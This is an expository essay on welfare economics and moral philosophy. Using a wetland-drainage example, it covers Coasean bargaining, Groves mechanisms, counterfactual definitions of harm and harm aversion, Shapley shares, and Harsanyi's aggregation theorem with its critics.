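Nobody outside the negotiation has to know what anything is worth to the parties, but the parties do have to know who has the right to do what, because they can't trade undefined rights. Coase's result also assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which he called "very unrealistic" because people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it.

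The households have 80 − 58 = 22 to spare. If the landowner has the right to drain and making the deal costs more than 22, or about 1.1 per household, there will be no deal and he will drain the wetland. If the households have the right to stop him, he won't drain it. So when bargaining costs this much, the law does affect what happens to the land.

Another difficulty with twenty households is that a household that refuses to contribute is just as safe from the flood if the others pay. If five refuse, the other fifteen would still pay up to 60, which is enough for the deal, so each household may hope to be one of the five. If six refuse, the remaining fourteen would pay at most 56, and the deal falls through.

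The landowner may also threaten to drain land he never meant to drain, to be paid for leaving it alone. Coase considered a similar trick, in which the rancher plans a larger herd to get a larger payment. He thought this was a preliminary to the agreement and wouldn't affect the herd's final size. He may be right about the herd, but the households would still be paying to prevent something that wasn't going to happen.

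Coase recognised that bargaining might not work when many people are affected, as with factory smoke. A single firm could buy all the land and make the decision itself, like the sole owner of the pasture. The government could regulate, or it could do nothing if regulation would cost more than the harm. He thought economists should compare how these arrangements work in practice.

### Payments that make honesty pay

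A council could also ask everyone what the drainage is worth to them, add up the answers and allow it if the total is positive. But the landowner would then have a reason to exaggerate his gain, and the households their losses.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, dealt with this problem in a firm with several divisions. The head of the firm has to make a decision that affects them all, such as how to share out a scarce resource, and relies on the managers for information. A manager who earns only his own division's profit may send the head false information. Groves's solution was to let each manager keep that profit and add a payment:

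payment to manager i = expected payoffs of all the other units − a constant

The manager's profit plus this payment equals the whole firm's expected total minus the constant. He can't change the constant, so he can earn more only by helping the firm earn more, which he does by giving the head accurate information.

Suppose the council uses this rule with the constant set at zero. If the drainage goes ahead, each person receives the sum of everyone else's reported gains, or pays it if it is negative. If it doesn't go ahead, nobody pays anything. The landowner would pay 72 for the drainage, the same as the Pigouvian charge. If he truthfully reports a gain of 50, the total is −22, the council refuses permission, and he ends up at 0. If he claims a gain of 90, the total becomes +18 and the council grants permission, but he gains only 50 and pays 72, which leaves him at −22.

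The households have no reason to lie either. With fourteen households, the true total is +2. A household that honestly reports its loss of 4 receives 50 + 8 − 52 = 6, which leaves it 2 better off after the loss. If it claimed a loss of 10, it would stop the drainage and gain nothing.

Groves proved that honesty is best for each manager as long as the others are honest too. His proof assumes that the divisions affect each other only through the head's decision, and that one manager's information reveals nothing about another division. Holmstrom (1979) credits Groves and Loeb with the stronger result that, when people can report their preferences in full, honesty is best whatever the others report. That result requires preferences to be linear in money, so that an extra pound is worth as much to someone who has just paid £72 as to someone who has paid nothing.

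The council doesn't need to know in advance what the drainage is worth to anyone, but it may need a lot of money. With fourteen households, it pays out 14 × 6 = 84 and collects 48 from the landowner and 6 from the buyer, so it is 30 short. A fixed fee of 1.875 from each of the sixteen participants would cover this. However, the council would have to set the fee without using the reports, which it needs to calculate the shortfall. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham note in *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* that schemes of this kind need further assumptions to avoid a deficit and to make people willing to take part.

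People can also cheat as a group. If all fourteen households agreed to report a loss of 3 instead of 4, each would receive 19 instead of 6. Groves assumes that everyone acts separately.

A simpler scheme gives every manager a share of the firm's total profit. Groves showed that this can also lead managers to do what is best for the firm, and the head needs less information to run it. But one manager's bad decision then reduces everyone's pay. Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes compared the two schemes experimentally in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*. They describe the Groves mechanism as "not observed in practice", although earlier experiments had supported it.

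### Counting the same loss twice

Concern for others makes the sum harder to calculate. Suppose the landowner gives the households' losses a quarter of the weight he gives his own. If we ask him what the drainage is worth to him, he will answer 50 − 20 = 30. Adding the buyer's 8 and the households' −80 gives −42 instead of −22, because we have counted the households' loss of 80 as 100. This error can change the sign of the total, which falls from +2 to −12 when there are fourteen households.

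Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, illustrates the problem with two people. The first cares only about his own welfare. The second cares about her own welfare plus half of his. They have to choose between two situations:

| | His welfare | Her welfare | Sum of welfare | Sum of what each cares about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation x | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Situation y | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 + 5 = 11 |

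The sum of welfare is higher in x, but the sum of what each of them cares about is higher in y. The second sum counts his welfare one and a half times and hers only once, so she is at a disadvantage because she cares about him. Ng thinks we should choose x.

Ng reports that the economist John Harsanyi wanted to leave all preferences about other people out of the sum, even kind ones, presumably for this reason. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about which goods and opportunities others should get "external preferences". There is a good case for leaving them out. Suppose a hundred strangers each give a tenth of full weight to what happens to one popular family. If the family loses 4, its loss counts as 4 + 100 × 0.1 × 4 = 44, but the same loss to a family nobody knows counts as 4. Malice would count too, so a neighbour who wanted the family flooded would make the flood look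 less bad.

But leaving out everything people feel about each other would also leave out real suffering. Ng objects to disregarding a mother's grief for her child, which may hurt her more than starvation. He also imagines drawing lots to decide which of two otherwise similar people has to die. One has no close friends, and the other has many relatives who love her. Most people would hope the second survives, because her death would cause more suffering. Counting her relatives' grief doesn't count her own loss twice.

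Ng separates "minding", where other people's misfortune makes someone less happy, from "concerning", where someone wants others to do well whether or not it affects her own happiness. He would count the first and leave out the second. Some economists told him that the second doesn't exist, since anyone who makes a sacrifice must be happier for having made it. He replies with a choice between two buttons. One makes you supremely happy and sends everyone else to hell. The other makes you very slightly less happy and gives everyone else a pleasant life. You will remember nothing afterwards, so guilt can't reduce your happiness. Ng thinks most people would still press the second button, choosing less happiness for themselves.

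The total in the landowner's case depends on what the 20 stands for. If he would lie awake thinking about the flooded houses, that is an extra loss and the total is −42. If he only prefers that the houses stay dry, and would prefer it just as much if he never heard of them again, the 20 reflects the households' loss, which the sum already includes, so the total is −22. He may not be able to say how much of the 20 is distress and how much is preference. Someone who thinks the sum should measure how far people get what they want, rather than how happy they are, may see no reason to ignore a wish just because it is about somebody else.

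A charge can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a project would bring the landowner 50 and cost others 30, for a total of 20. If he already cares about the others as much as about himself and must also pay a charge of 30, he may calculate 50 − 30 − 30 = −10 and give up a project worth pursuing, unless he counts the benefit to whoever receives the money.

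## Compared with what is a side effect a harm?

The households lose 80 only if we compare the drained wetland with an untouched one. If we compare it with something else, the same ditches can seem to do more harm, less harm or none.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an act harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Suppose a house floods in a storm after the ditches are dug. Digging them harmed the household if the house would not have flooded without them, but not if it would have flooded anyway.

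Comparing an action with what would have happened without it can give counterintuitive results. Suppose Alice considers giving Bob her golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bob would have been better off without that decision, so Alice seems to have harmed him, although most people would say she only failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues therefore ask users of the definition to name a default action. If the default is that Alice keeps her own clubs, keeping them does no harm. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him.

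### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing, including what other people might then do. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a neighbour will drain the wetland if the landowner leaves it alone, and that this would bring the landowner and the grain buyer nothing. The households then face half of the extra flood risk even if the landowner does nothing, so the loss due to the landowner falls from 80 to 40, and N(G) rises from −22 to 50 + 8 − 40 = 18.

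That figure applies if the neighbour would only have broken even by draining the wetland. If he would have gained 40, his expected loss is 20 when the landowner drains it first, and the total is −2.

We could also compare the result with the situation before the work began, which is often easier to measure, but this can credit the landowner with improvements that somebody else made. Suppose somebody else opens a reservoir upstream in the same year, and it lowers each household's chance of a flood by 0.06. Each household's risk is then only 0.04 higher than the year before. The households' expected loss seems to be 20 × 0.04 × 40 = 32, and the total seems to be 26. The ditches still cause them an expected loss of 80.

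Normal practice is another possible baseline. Draining half of the wetlands had a total of 16, so if most farmers in the valley do that, draining everything is 38 worse than normal. If most of them drain everything, the landowner who does the same makes no difference compared with normal practice. This kind of baseline is common in medicine. A doctor who fails to give the standard treatment harms a patient who dies for lack of it. On the reading that Richens and colleagues suggest, a passer-by who has no duty of care and also does nothing has only failed to benefit the patient.

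The baseline could also be the next-best act. The orchard had a total of 25, so draining the wetland is 47 worse.

Changing the baseline can change the sign of a total, but it doesn't change the order of the options if we measure them all from the same baseline. Compared with the year before the reservoir, draining the wetland totals 26 and leaving it alone totals 48, so draining is still 22 worse. But the neighbour's plans can change which option is best, because they affect what will happen if the landowner does nothing.

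An agent who only wants the highest total can use any fixed baseline. The choice of baseline affects decisions when the agent gives harms more weight than benefits.

### Benefit minus harm

Richens and colleagues turn the comparative account into numbers. For each way things could turn out, they compare a person's utility after the act, U, with the utility she would have had under the default action, U*:

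harm = max(0, U* − U)

benefit = max(0, U − U*)

If the act leaves her worse off, the shortfall is the harm and the benefit is zero. If it leaves her better off, the surplus is the benefit and the harm is zero. Expected harm and expected benefit are the averages of these amounts, with the probabilities as weights. Their theorem states that

EU(act) − EU(default) = expected benefit − expected harm

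Benefit minus harm equals U − U* in every possible case, because one of the two is the size of the difference and the other is zero. Expected benefit minus expected harm therefore equals the expected value of U − U*. If the default is not pursuing G, that expected value is the change in expected utility that goes into N(G). So the net total benefit is everyone's expected benefits minus everyone's expected harms, with the same weights as before.

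The same change in expected utility can come from different amounts of harm and benefit. Each household below the wetland has an expected loss of 4. If the ditches only add floods, the expected harm is 4 and the expected benefit is zero. But the ditches might instead add a 0.15 chance of a summer flood and remove a 0.05 chance of a winter flood. If the two never fall in the same year, the expected harm is then 6 and the expected benefit is 2, which also leaves a loss of 4.

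### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80%.

They assume that three things are independent of each other: whether a patient would survive untreated, whether treatment 1 works on her, and whether she is allergic to treatment 2. Of 100 patients, we would then expect:

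| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |

If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8, so an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between them. Treatment 2 saves ten more patients than treatment 1 but kills ten who would have lived, and the two effects cancel out. Yet Richens and colleagues write that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

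To represent this preference, they subtract a penalty for harm:

harm-penalised utility = U − λ × harm

λ (lambda) is the agent's harm aversion. When λ is 0, the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. When λ is 1, it takes two units of benefit to make up for each unit of harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever λ is, and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any harm aversion chooses treatment 1.

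Besides breaking ties, harm aversion can lead an agent to choose a treatment under which more patients die. Suppose treatment 2 saved another five patients in every hundred and killed as many as before. With λ at 1, it would score 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75, so the agent would still choose treatment 1, and five more patients in every hundred would die than under treatment 2.

The result also depends on the default. If treatment 2 is already the standard treatment and we use it as the baseline, it does no harm by definition. Treatment 1 then harms the patients who die after taking it but would have lived with treatment 2. Of every hundred patients given treatment 1, 20 die, and 80% of those, or 16, would have lived with treatment 2. A harm-averse doctor would now choose treatment 2, so harm aversion can favour whatever people already do.

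Harm aversion is different from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her automated assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, cancel it and return $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. An assistant that penalises variable returns never makes the trade, however large or small the penalty, because the trade doesn't change the variation. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if λ is above about 12, because it leaves Alice better off in every case. If λ is lower, the assistant multiplies her investment by 20.

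Richens and colleagues prove that, for any fixed score based only on circumstances, acts and outcomes, some change in the effects of the acts would make the score favour a needlessly harmful act. An act is needlessly harmful if another act has at least as much expected utility and does less harm. Suppose a designer tries to avoid counterfactuals by marking down deaths that follow treatment 2, and the two treatments then swap effects. Treatment 1 would now kill ten in every hundred who would have lived untreated, and treatment 2 would kill nobody. Both would still have a survival rate of 80%, but the score would still mark down deaths after treatment 2 and so favour treatment 1. The theorem applies when outcomes matter enough to the person affected. It proves that a damaging change is possible but doesn't show that one is likely.

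### What a trial cannot show

The figures of 0 and 10 deaths came from assumptions about how the treatments work. A trial couldn't measure them, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. The trial would show only that 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients survive.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, explain how to find the limits that such figures place on harm. A treatment can't have killed more patients than died after taking it, so it harmed at most 20%. But it may have harmed nobody and saved 30%. These limits are the same for both treatments, so we can't learn from the trial which one kills people who would have lived without it.

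Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) explain in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* that records from ordinary practice can sometimes narrow the range. Suppose 20% of patients die when everyone in a trial takes treatment 2, but only 12% die in ordinary practice, where some patients choose not to take it. Then at least 8% of patients would die with the treatment but live without it. Treatment 1 could never produce this pattern, because everyone who dies after taking it would also have died without it. The method requires the patients in the trial to be like those outside it, and Dawid and Senn think the conditions for such an analysis will almost never hold in practice.

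Otherwise, the figure for harm depends on a model. Richens and colleagues used one for the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on data from several trials. In their model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. But the trials couldn't show how the same patient would have responded to a different dose, so the researchers had to make an assumption about it.

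Dawid and Senn also doubt that there is any fact about how a patient would have responded to a treatment she never took, unless the laws of physics fully determine the future. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes a compromise that keeps counterfactuals but drops the assumption of determinism.

### Should this kind of harm guide decisions?

Dawid and Senn would object to using the figures even if we knew them exactly, and they call the approach "dangerously misguided". Giving each patient the treatment with the best chance of recovery leads to the most recoveries overall, so a rule that chooses differently can only reduce that total. Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that more people will generally die under a policy that gives counterfactual harm extra weight. They add that patients would almost never find out whether a treatment had harmed them in this sense, so nobody could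 check the policy's results directly.

Under Sarvet and Stensrud's alternative definition, which they call interventionist harm, a treatment harms a patient if it lowers the expected utility of people with the same relevant known characteristics. As long as doctors can't tell who is allergic, neither treatment is harmful, because both raise the chance of survival from 50% to 80%. If a test for the allergy became available, giving treatment 2 to a patient who tested positive would be harmful. They later argued, in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), that the two definitions lead to equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

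The objection about extra deaths applies when treatment 2 has a survival rate of 85% and a harm-averse agent still rejects it, but not to the original pair of treatments, where the same number of patients survive either way. Someone who defends rejecting treatment 2 in the 85% case has to think that a death caused by a doctor is worse than a death the doctor failed to prevent.

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) gives an example that makes this view look absurd. A player has to fire one of two guns at himself. Each holds one bullet, but the first has six chambers and the second has seven. He gets the first gun by default but may switch to the second. If the two outcomes are independent, switching saves his life with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and kills him with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. If harm counts double, the 5/42 becomes 10/42 and outweighs the 6/42, so under this rule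 he should keep the first gun, even though it is more likely to kill him.

Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest treating each gun's survival probability as the outcome. Switching guns then raises the player's chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7 and does him no harm. They contrast this with two antidotes to a snakebite. One fails for the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and the other fails for the 1/7 with an unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved. The old antidote can therefore still be the better choice under a harm-averse rule.

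In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend harm aversion against the charge of incoherence. They prove that it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if the description of each outcome includes what would have happened under the other options. They also show that, under mild conditions, the special weight on harm disappears if one averages over chance first, because an ordinary utility function would then recommend the same decisions.

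Their own example has the same probabilities as the guns. A judge can release people before trial or demand cash bail. After release, 5/6 avoid a new arrest, compared with 6/7 under bail. If the outcomes are again independent, bail prevents a new arrest for about 14% of people and causes one for about 12%. A judge could reasonably think it worse to cause a crime by coercion than to fail to prevent one. Harm aversion can therefore be a coherent preference, but that doesn't mean anyone ought to share it.

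### When a second cause is waiting

A comparison with what would have happened otherwise can also miss harm that seems obvious. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so by this comparison the heart attack did him no harm.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use two conditions instead. The person must end up below a default utility, and the act or event must have caused that outcome rather than a better one. To test for causation, they may hold some of the actual facts fixed. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, so they hold that fixed and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so the heart attack harmed him.

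The default utility that Beckers and colleagues use often depends on custom. American waiters rely on tips, so the default includes a tip, and a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. In a country where nobody expects a tip, the same customer does no harm. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what people are disagreeing about.

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues apply a numerical version to the two treatments and find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. They compare all the options at once, so treatment 1 harms the patients who die after taking it but would have lived with treatment 2. The 20% includes everyone treatment 2 kills, even those who would have died of the disease.

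Richens and colleagues reply that people normally judge a medicine's harms against no treatment. It seems odd to call treatment 1 harmful when it never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment would. They also describe a drowning soldier whose officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't shoot, a rescue would have succeeded, so the rival definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier.

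For cases like Batman's, Richens and colleagues would leave out some of an act's effects. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have robbed him, they ignore that Alice's theft stopped Eve's. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to choose which effects to ignore. But their own default utility also leaves a lot to the modeller's judgement.

### Two polluters and one river

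Suppose two factories each release enough waste to kill all the fish in a river. Each factory gains 20, and a fishing village loses 60. If either factory had not polluted, the other would still have killed the fish, so by the simple test neither does any harm. Each factory's pollution then has a net total benefit of +20 when counted separately, but the two together have a net total benefit of −20, because the factories gain 40 and the village loses 60.

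The simple test can also count too much harm. In the earlier example, either of the two wetlands was enough to hold back the floodwater, and the village lost 150 when both were drained. The village would have avoided that loss if either owner had not drained their land. By the test, each owner therefore does 150 of harm, for a total of 300, twice the actual loss.

Derek Parfit discussed this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using the example of two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The group that does the harm is the smallest one that would have prevented it if all its members had acted differently. This includes both factories and leaves out bystanders. Together, the factories harm the village by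 60. If they can decide together, they should compare their joint total of −20 with the total of 0 if both hold back.

But this doesn't give a figure for each factory, and it may not help a manager who has to decide alone. If she is sure the other factory will pollute, she loses 20 by stopping and saves no fish. If she thinks the other has a 0.5 chance of stopping, polluting has an expected harm of 30 and an expected total of −10. Polluting lowers the expected total whenever that chance is above one third.

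In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result into shares. An agent's share is the amount it adds to the result when the agents act one after another, averaged over every possible order. Whichever factory goes first adds a loss of 60, and the second adds nothing, so each factory's share is 30. With the wetlands, the first owner adds no loss and the second adds 150, so each owner's share is 75. The shares always add up to the actual loss.

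Shapley shares may be useful for deciding who should pay, but they can mislead someone deciding what to do. A factory's share of 30 is more than the 20 it gains, which suggests that it should stop polluting even if the other factory is certain to kill the fish anyway. Calculating the shares also requires an estimate of the damage from every combination of polluters, which means 1,023 estimates for ten factories. Because the shares depend only on the damage, a factory that releases ten times the fatal amount gets the same share as one that releases barely enough to kill the fish.

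## What justifies adding up the utilities of different beings, and on what scale?

In the wetland total, the households' loss of 80 is subtracted from the landowner's gain of 50 and the grain buyer's gain of 8. This assumes that adding is the right way to combine gains and losses that fall on different people, and that a unit of utility is the same amount for a household as for the landowner.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

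In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) acknowledged that critics had discredited the simple idea of social welfare as a sum of utilities that we can measure and compare by intuition. He then derived a sum from three conditions that don't mention adding:

- Each person's ranking of the options, lotteries among them, obeys the expected utility axioms.
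- The social ranking, which orders the same options by how good they are overall, obeys them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the social ranking.

Economists call a rule that makes the social ranking follow unanimous views a Pareto condition. The theorem states that, under these three conditions, there are weights for which the social ranking orders the options by

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

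Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with two people who are dividing fruit. We can use the same idea for the landowner and one villager. Write (a, b) for an outcome with utility a for the landowner and b for the villager, and W(a, b) for its social utility. Set the scales so that leaving the wetland alone is (0, 0) and W(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

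- Together: heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0).
- Apart: heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b).

In both tosses the landowner has an even chance of a and the villager has an even chance of b. Both are indifferent, so the social ranking must be indifferent as well. Since it goes by expected utility,

½W(a, b) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(a, 0) + ½W(0, b)

and because W(0, 0) is zero, W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b). The social utility is already a sum of one part for each person.

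Each part must also grow in proportion to that person's utility. The landowner is indifferent between a guaranteed (0.3, 0) and a lottery with a 0.3 chance of (1, 0) and otherwise (0, 0), and the villager gets 0 either way. So W(0.3, 0) = 0.3 × W(1, 0). Similar reasoning works for any other number a, so W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0), where W(1, 0) is a fixed weight. The villager's part is likewise proportional to the villager's utility.

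The proof needs outcomes such as (a, 0) and (0, b) to be possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk see no harm in this, since ethics can consider situations that never arise in practice. Unanimous indifference alone would also allow zero or negative weights. To rule these out, we can add the condition that an option is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities, but it doesn't determine how large each weight is. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) points out that comparisons between people enter the result through these weights. The theorem is as compatible with a weight of 0.1 for each household as with a weight of 1.

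Later work suggests that the result doesn't depend on Harsanyi's exact conditions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) finds that if a social ranking violates the Pareto condition only slightly, it is still close to a weighted sum. Cibinel derives a sum of utilities from statewise dominance (the principle that a policy is better if it turns out better however the uncertainty is resolved) and a Pareto condition for lotteries. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) deals with people with incomplete preferences, who sometimes neither prefer one of two options nor find them equally good.

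### Do the numbers measure welfare?

The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from people's rankings of lotteries. The economist Amartya Sen objected that such numbers needn't measure how well off anyone is. He complained, in a passage quoted in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015), that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could be added up to give social welfare.

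Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. One option gives two people 5 units of welfare each, and another gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. Total welfare is 10 in both cases, but the sum of utilities is √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47 for the equal option and √10 + 0 ≈ 3.16 for the unequal one, so the social ranking favours equality. This ranking satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions, but it is prioritarian rather than utilitarian, because it treats a gain in welfare as mattering more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

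The economist John Weymark pointed out that whether we rank outcomes by a sum depends on which numbers we use to represent utility. If a and b are two people's utilities, the numbers 2ᵃ and 2ᵇ rank outcomes in the same order for each person. Ranking outcomes by a + b is therefore the same as ranking them by the product of the new numbers, because 2ᵃ × 2ᵇ = 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ. The averages of the new numbers no longer match each person's ranking of lotteries, but the axioms are only about preferences and don't require numbers whose averages match.

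Fleurbaey and Mongin reply in Harsanyi's defense by imagining a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of people's welfare. They assume that she can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Her ranking of riskless outcomes then follows both the sum of welfare and a sum of the utilities from the lotteries. If people's situations vary enough, the two sums can give the same order only if each person's utility is a stretched or shifted version of that person's welfare. The utilities therefore do measure welfare, and anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank options by a weighted sum of it.

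This shows that a utilitarian can consistently use the theorem. It seems less useful against a prioritarian, who could start from a sum of square roots of welfare, make the same assumption about lotteries and conclude that the utilities are those square roots.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, questions whether there was ever a separate quantity that the utilities could fail to measure. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't determine how much larger one improvement was than another. Harsanyi proposed a way to determine this, and she calls the objection that his utilities may not measure well-being "a semantic storm in a teacup". Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare this ambiguity to saying that one box is twice the size of another, which could refer to height, volume or the area of one side.

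Even if Sen is right, the theorem links how cautious we should be about one person's welfare to whether we should give priority to the worse off. Someone whose utility is proportional to her welfare is neutral about risk, so a guaranteed 5 units of welfare is exactly as good for her as an even chance of 10 or nothing. If her utility is the square root of her welfare, the guaranteed 5 is better. If we think that caution about one's own welfare is right, and the same for everyone, we should give priority to the worse off. If we want to add welfare without that priority, we have to accept that an even chance of doubling all of a person's welfare or losing it is no worse for her than keeping what she has. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this is implausible at first sight. They suggest there may still be a case for neutrality, because if the theorem requires the same attitude to risk for everyone,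 neutrality is the one that favours neither caution nor risk-taking.

Some people are more cautious than others, so the sum of two people's utilities can depend on which of them gets the larger share of welfare, even though nobody would say that either matters more.

### Fair chances and fair shares

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper, Diamond (1967) raised an objection about fairness. Suppose the village has one spare house above the flood line, and Ann and Bob need it equally. Giving it to Ann produces utilities of (1, 0) and giving it to Bob produces (0, 1), so with equal weights the total is 1 either way. Tossing a coin for it also has an expected total of 1, so by this measure all three options are equally good. But a coin toss gives Bob a chance, and many people would think it better than giving Ann the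 house outright.

If the social ranking satisfies the independence axiom, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, we can replace one with the other inside a lottery without making the lottery better or worse. An even chance of each is therefore as good as (1, 0) for certain. Anyone who thinks the two outcomes are equally good but prefers the coin toss has to reject independence for the social ranking.

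Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, gives an example about fairness in outcomes rather than chances. It uses the two coin tosses from the proof, with a and b both equal to 1. In one toss, Ann and Bob either both get a house or both go without. In the other, exactly one of them gets a house. Each has an even chance of a house in both tosses, so by the theorem the tosses are equally good. Keeney notes that a group might still prefer that both succeed or fail together, because that is fair to both. A group with this preference would have to give up the Pareto condition. Diamond's complaint doesn't apply, since Ann and Bob have equal chances in both tosses.

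Harsanyi replied to Diamond in 1975 that giving random draws a moral value of their own would lead to very counterintuitive policies. *Social welfare functions and fairness* suggests that Harsanyi mistakenly treated a coin toss as one of the options to rank, because it looks like an uncertain prospect, when it is a procedure for choosing between them. On this view, we can rank allocations by the sum of utilities and still insist on a fair way to choose between equally good ones.

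We could also count fairness as part of the outcomes. If Bob would resent being passed over without a chance, and this lowers his utility by 0.2, then giving Ann the house outright has a total utility of 0.8, while tossing a coin has a total of 1. That is reasonable if Bob does mind. But if he never finds out, we would have to subtract the 0.2 for the unfairness itself, and a theory that lets us include anything in an outcome rules out little.

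### When people disagree about the odds

Harsanyi's theorem is about lotteries with known probabilities. Suppose two gentlemen are thinking of fighting a duel. For each of them, winning is worth 1, losing is worth −5 and not fighting is worth 0. Each is 0.85 sure that he will win, so each expects

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1

Both would rather fight, so a Pareto condition would make the duel socially better. But one of them will win and the other will lose, and the total will be 1 − 5 = −4. If an onlooker gives the first man a probability p of winning, her expected total is

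[p − 5(1 − p)] + [(1 − p) − 5p] = −4

whatever p is.

The men can't both be right, because the chances of winning they give themselves add up to 1.7. Each would want to fight only if he put his own chance above 5/6. If they agreed on p, this could be true of at most one of them, so they would never agree to fight and the conflict with the sum wouldn't arise.

Economists normally assume that people form their own probabilities, as in Savage's theory, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't carry over well to that setting. We then have to choose between respecting what people want beforehand and respecting how things will turn out for them. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, consider this a more serious problem than Sen's.

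*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) reports that Philippe Mongin traced the problem in 1997 to what he called spurious unanimity, where people agree because the differences in their tastes and the differences in their beliefs cancel out. For example, a farmer might support a new dam because he expects dry years, and a boatman because he expects wet ones. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues proposed applying the Pareto condition only to choices where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. The planner's utility is then again a weighted sum of people's utilities, and her probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, she would give each duellist a 0.5 chance of winning and stop the duel.

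This is a reason to use one estimate of the flood risk for the whole table, as in the earlier flood engineer example. If each person used their own estimate, we might approve a project that nobody could expect to have a positive total.

### Rivals to the sum

Suppose we have settled on a common scale and must choose between an outcome with utilities (10, 0) and one with (4, 4). Four rules give these scores:

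| Rule | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | (10, 0) |
| Maximin: the lowest utility | 0 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Priority: the sum of square roots | 3.16 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Product | 0 | 16 | (4, 4) |

Harsanyi also argued for the sum by imagining an observer who has to choose without knowing which of the two people she will be. If she gives each possibility a probability of one half, she expects 5 from (10, 0) and 4 from (4, 4), so she chooses the unequal outcome. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but denied that someone so ignorant should assign probabilities. He thought she would protect herself against the worst outcome, which leads to maximin. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) reports that critics have asked how anyone could know that all rational people would accept either principle.

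Maximin has the drawback that it counts only the utility of the worst off, so it ranks (4.01, 4.01) above (4, 1,000). The sum counts everyone's utility, but under it a large enough gain for one person can make up for any loss to another. Some philosophers reject this because the two are separate persons.

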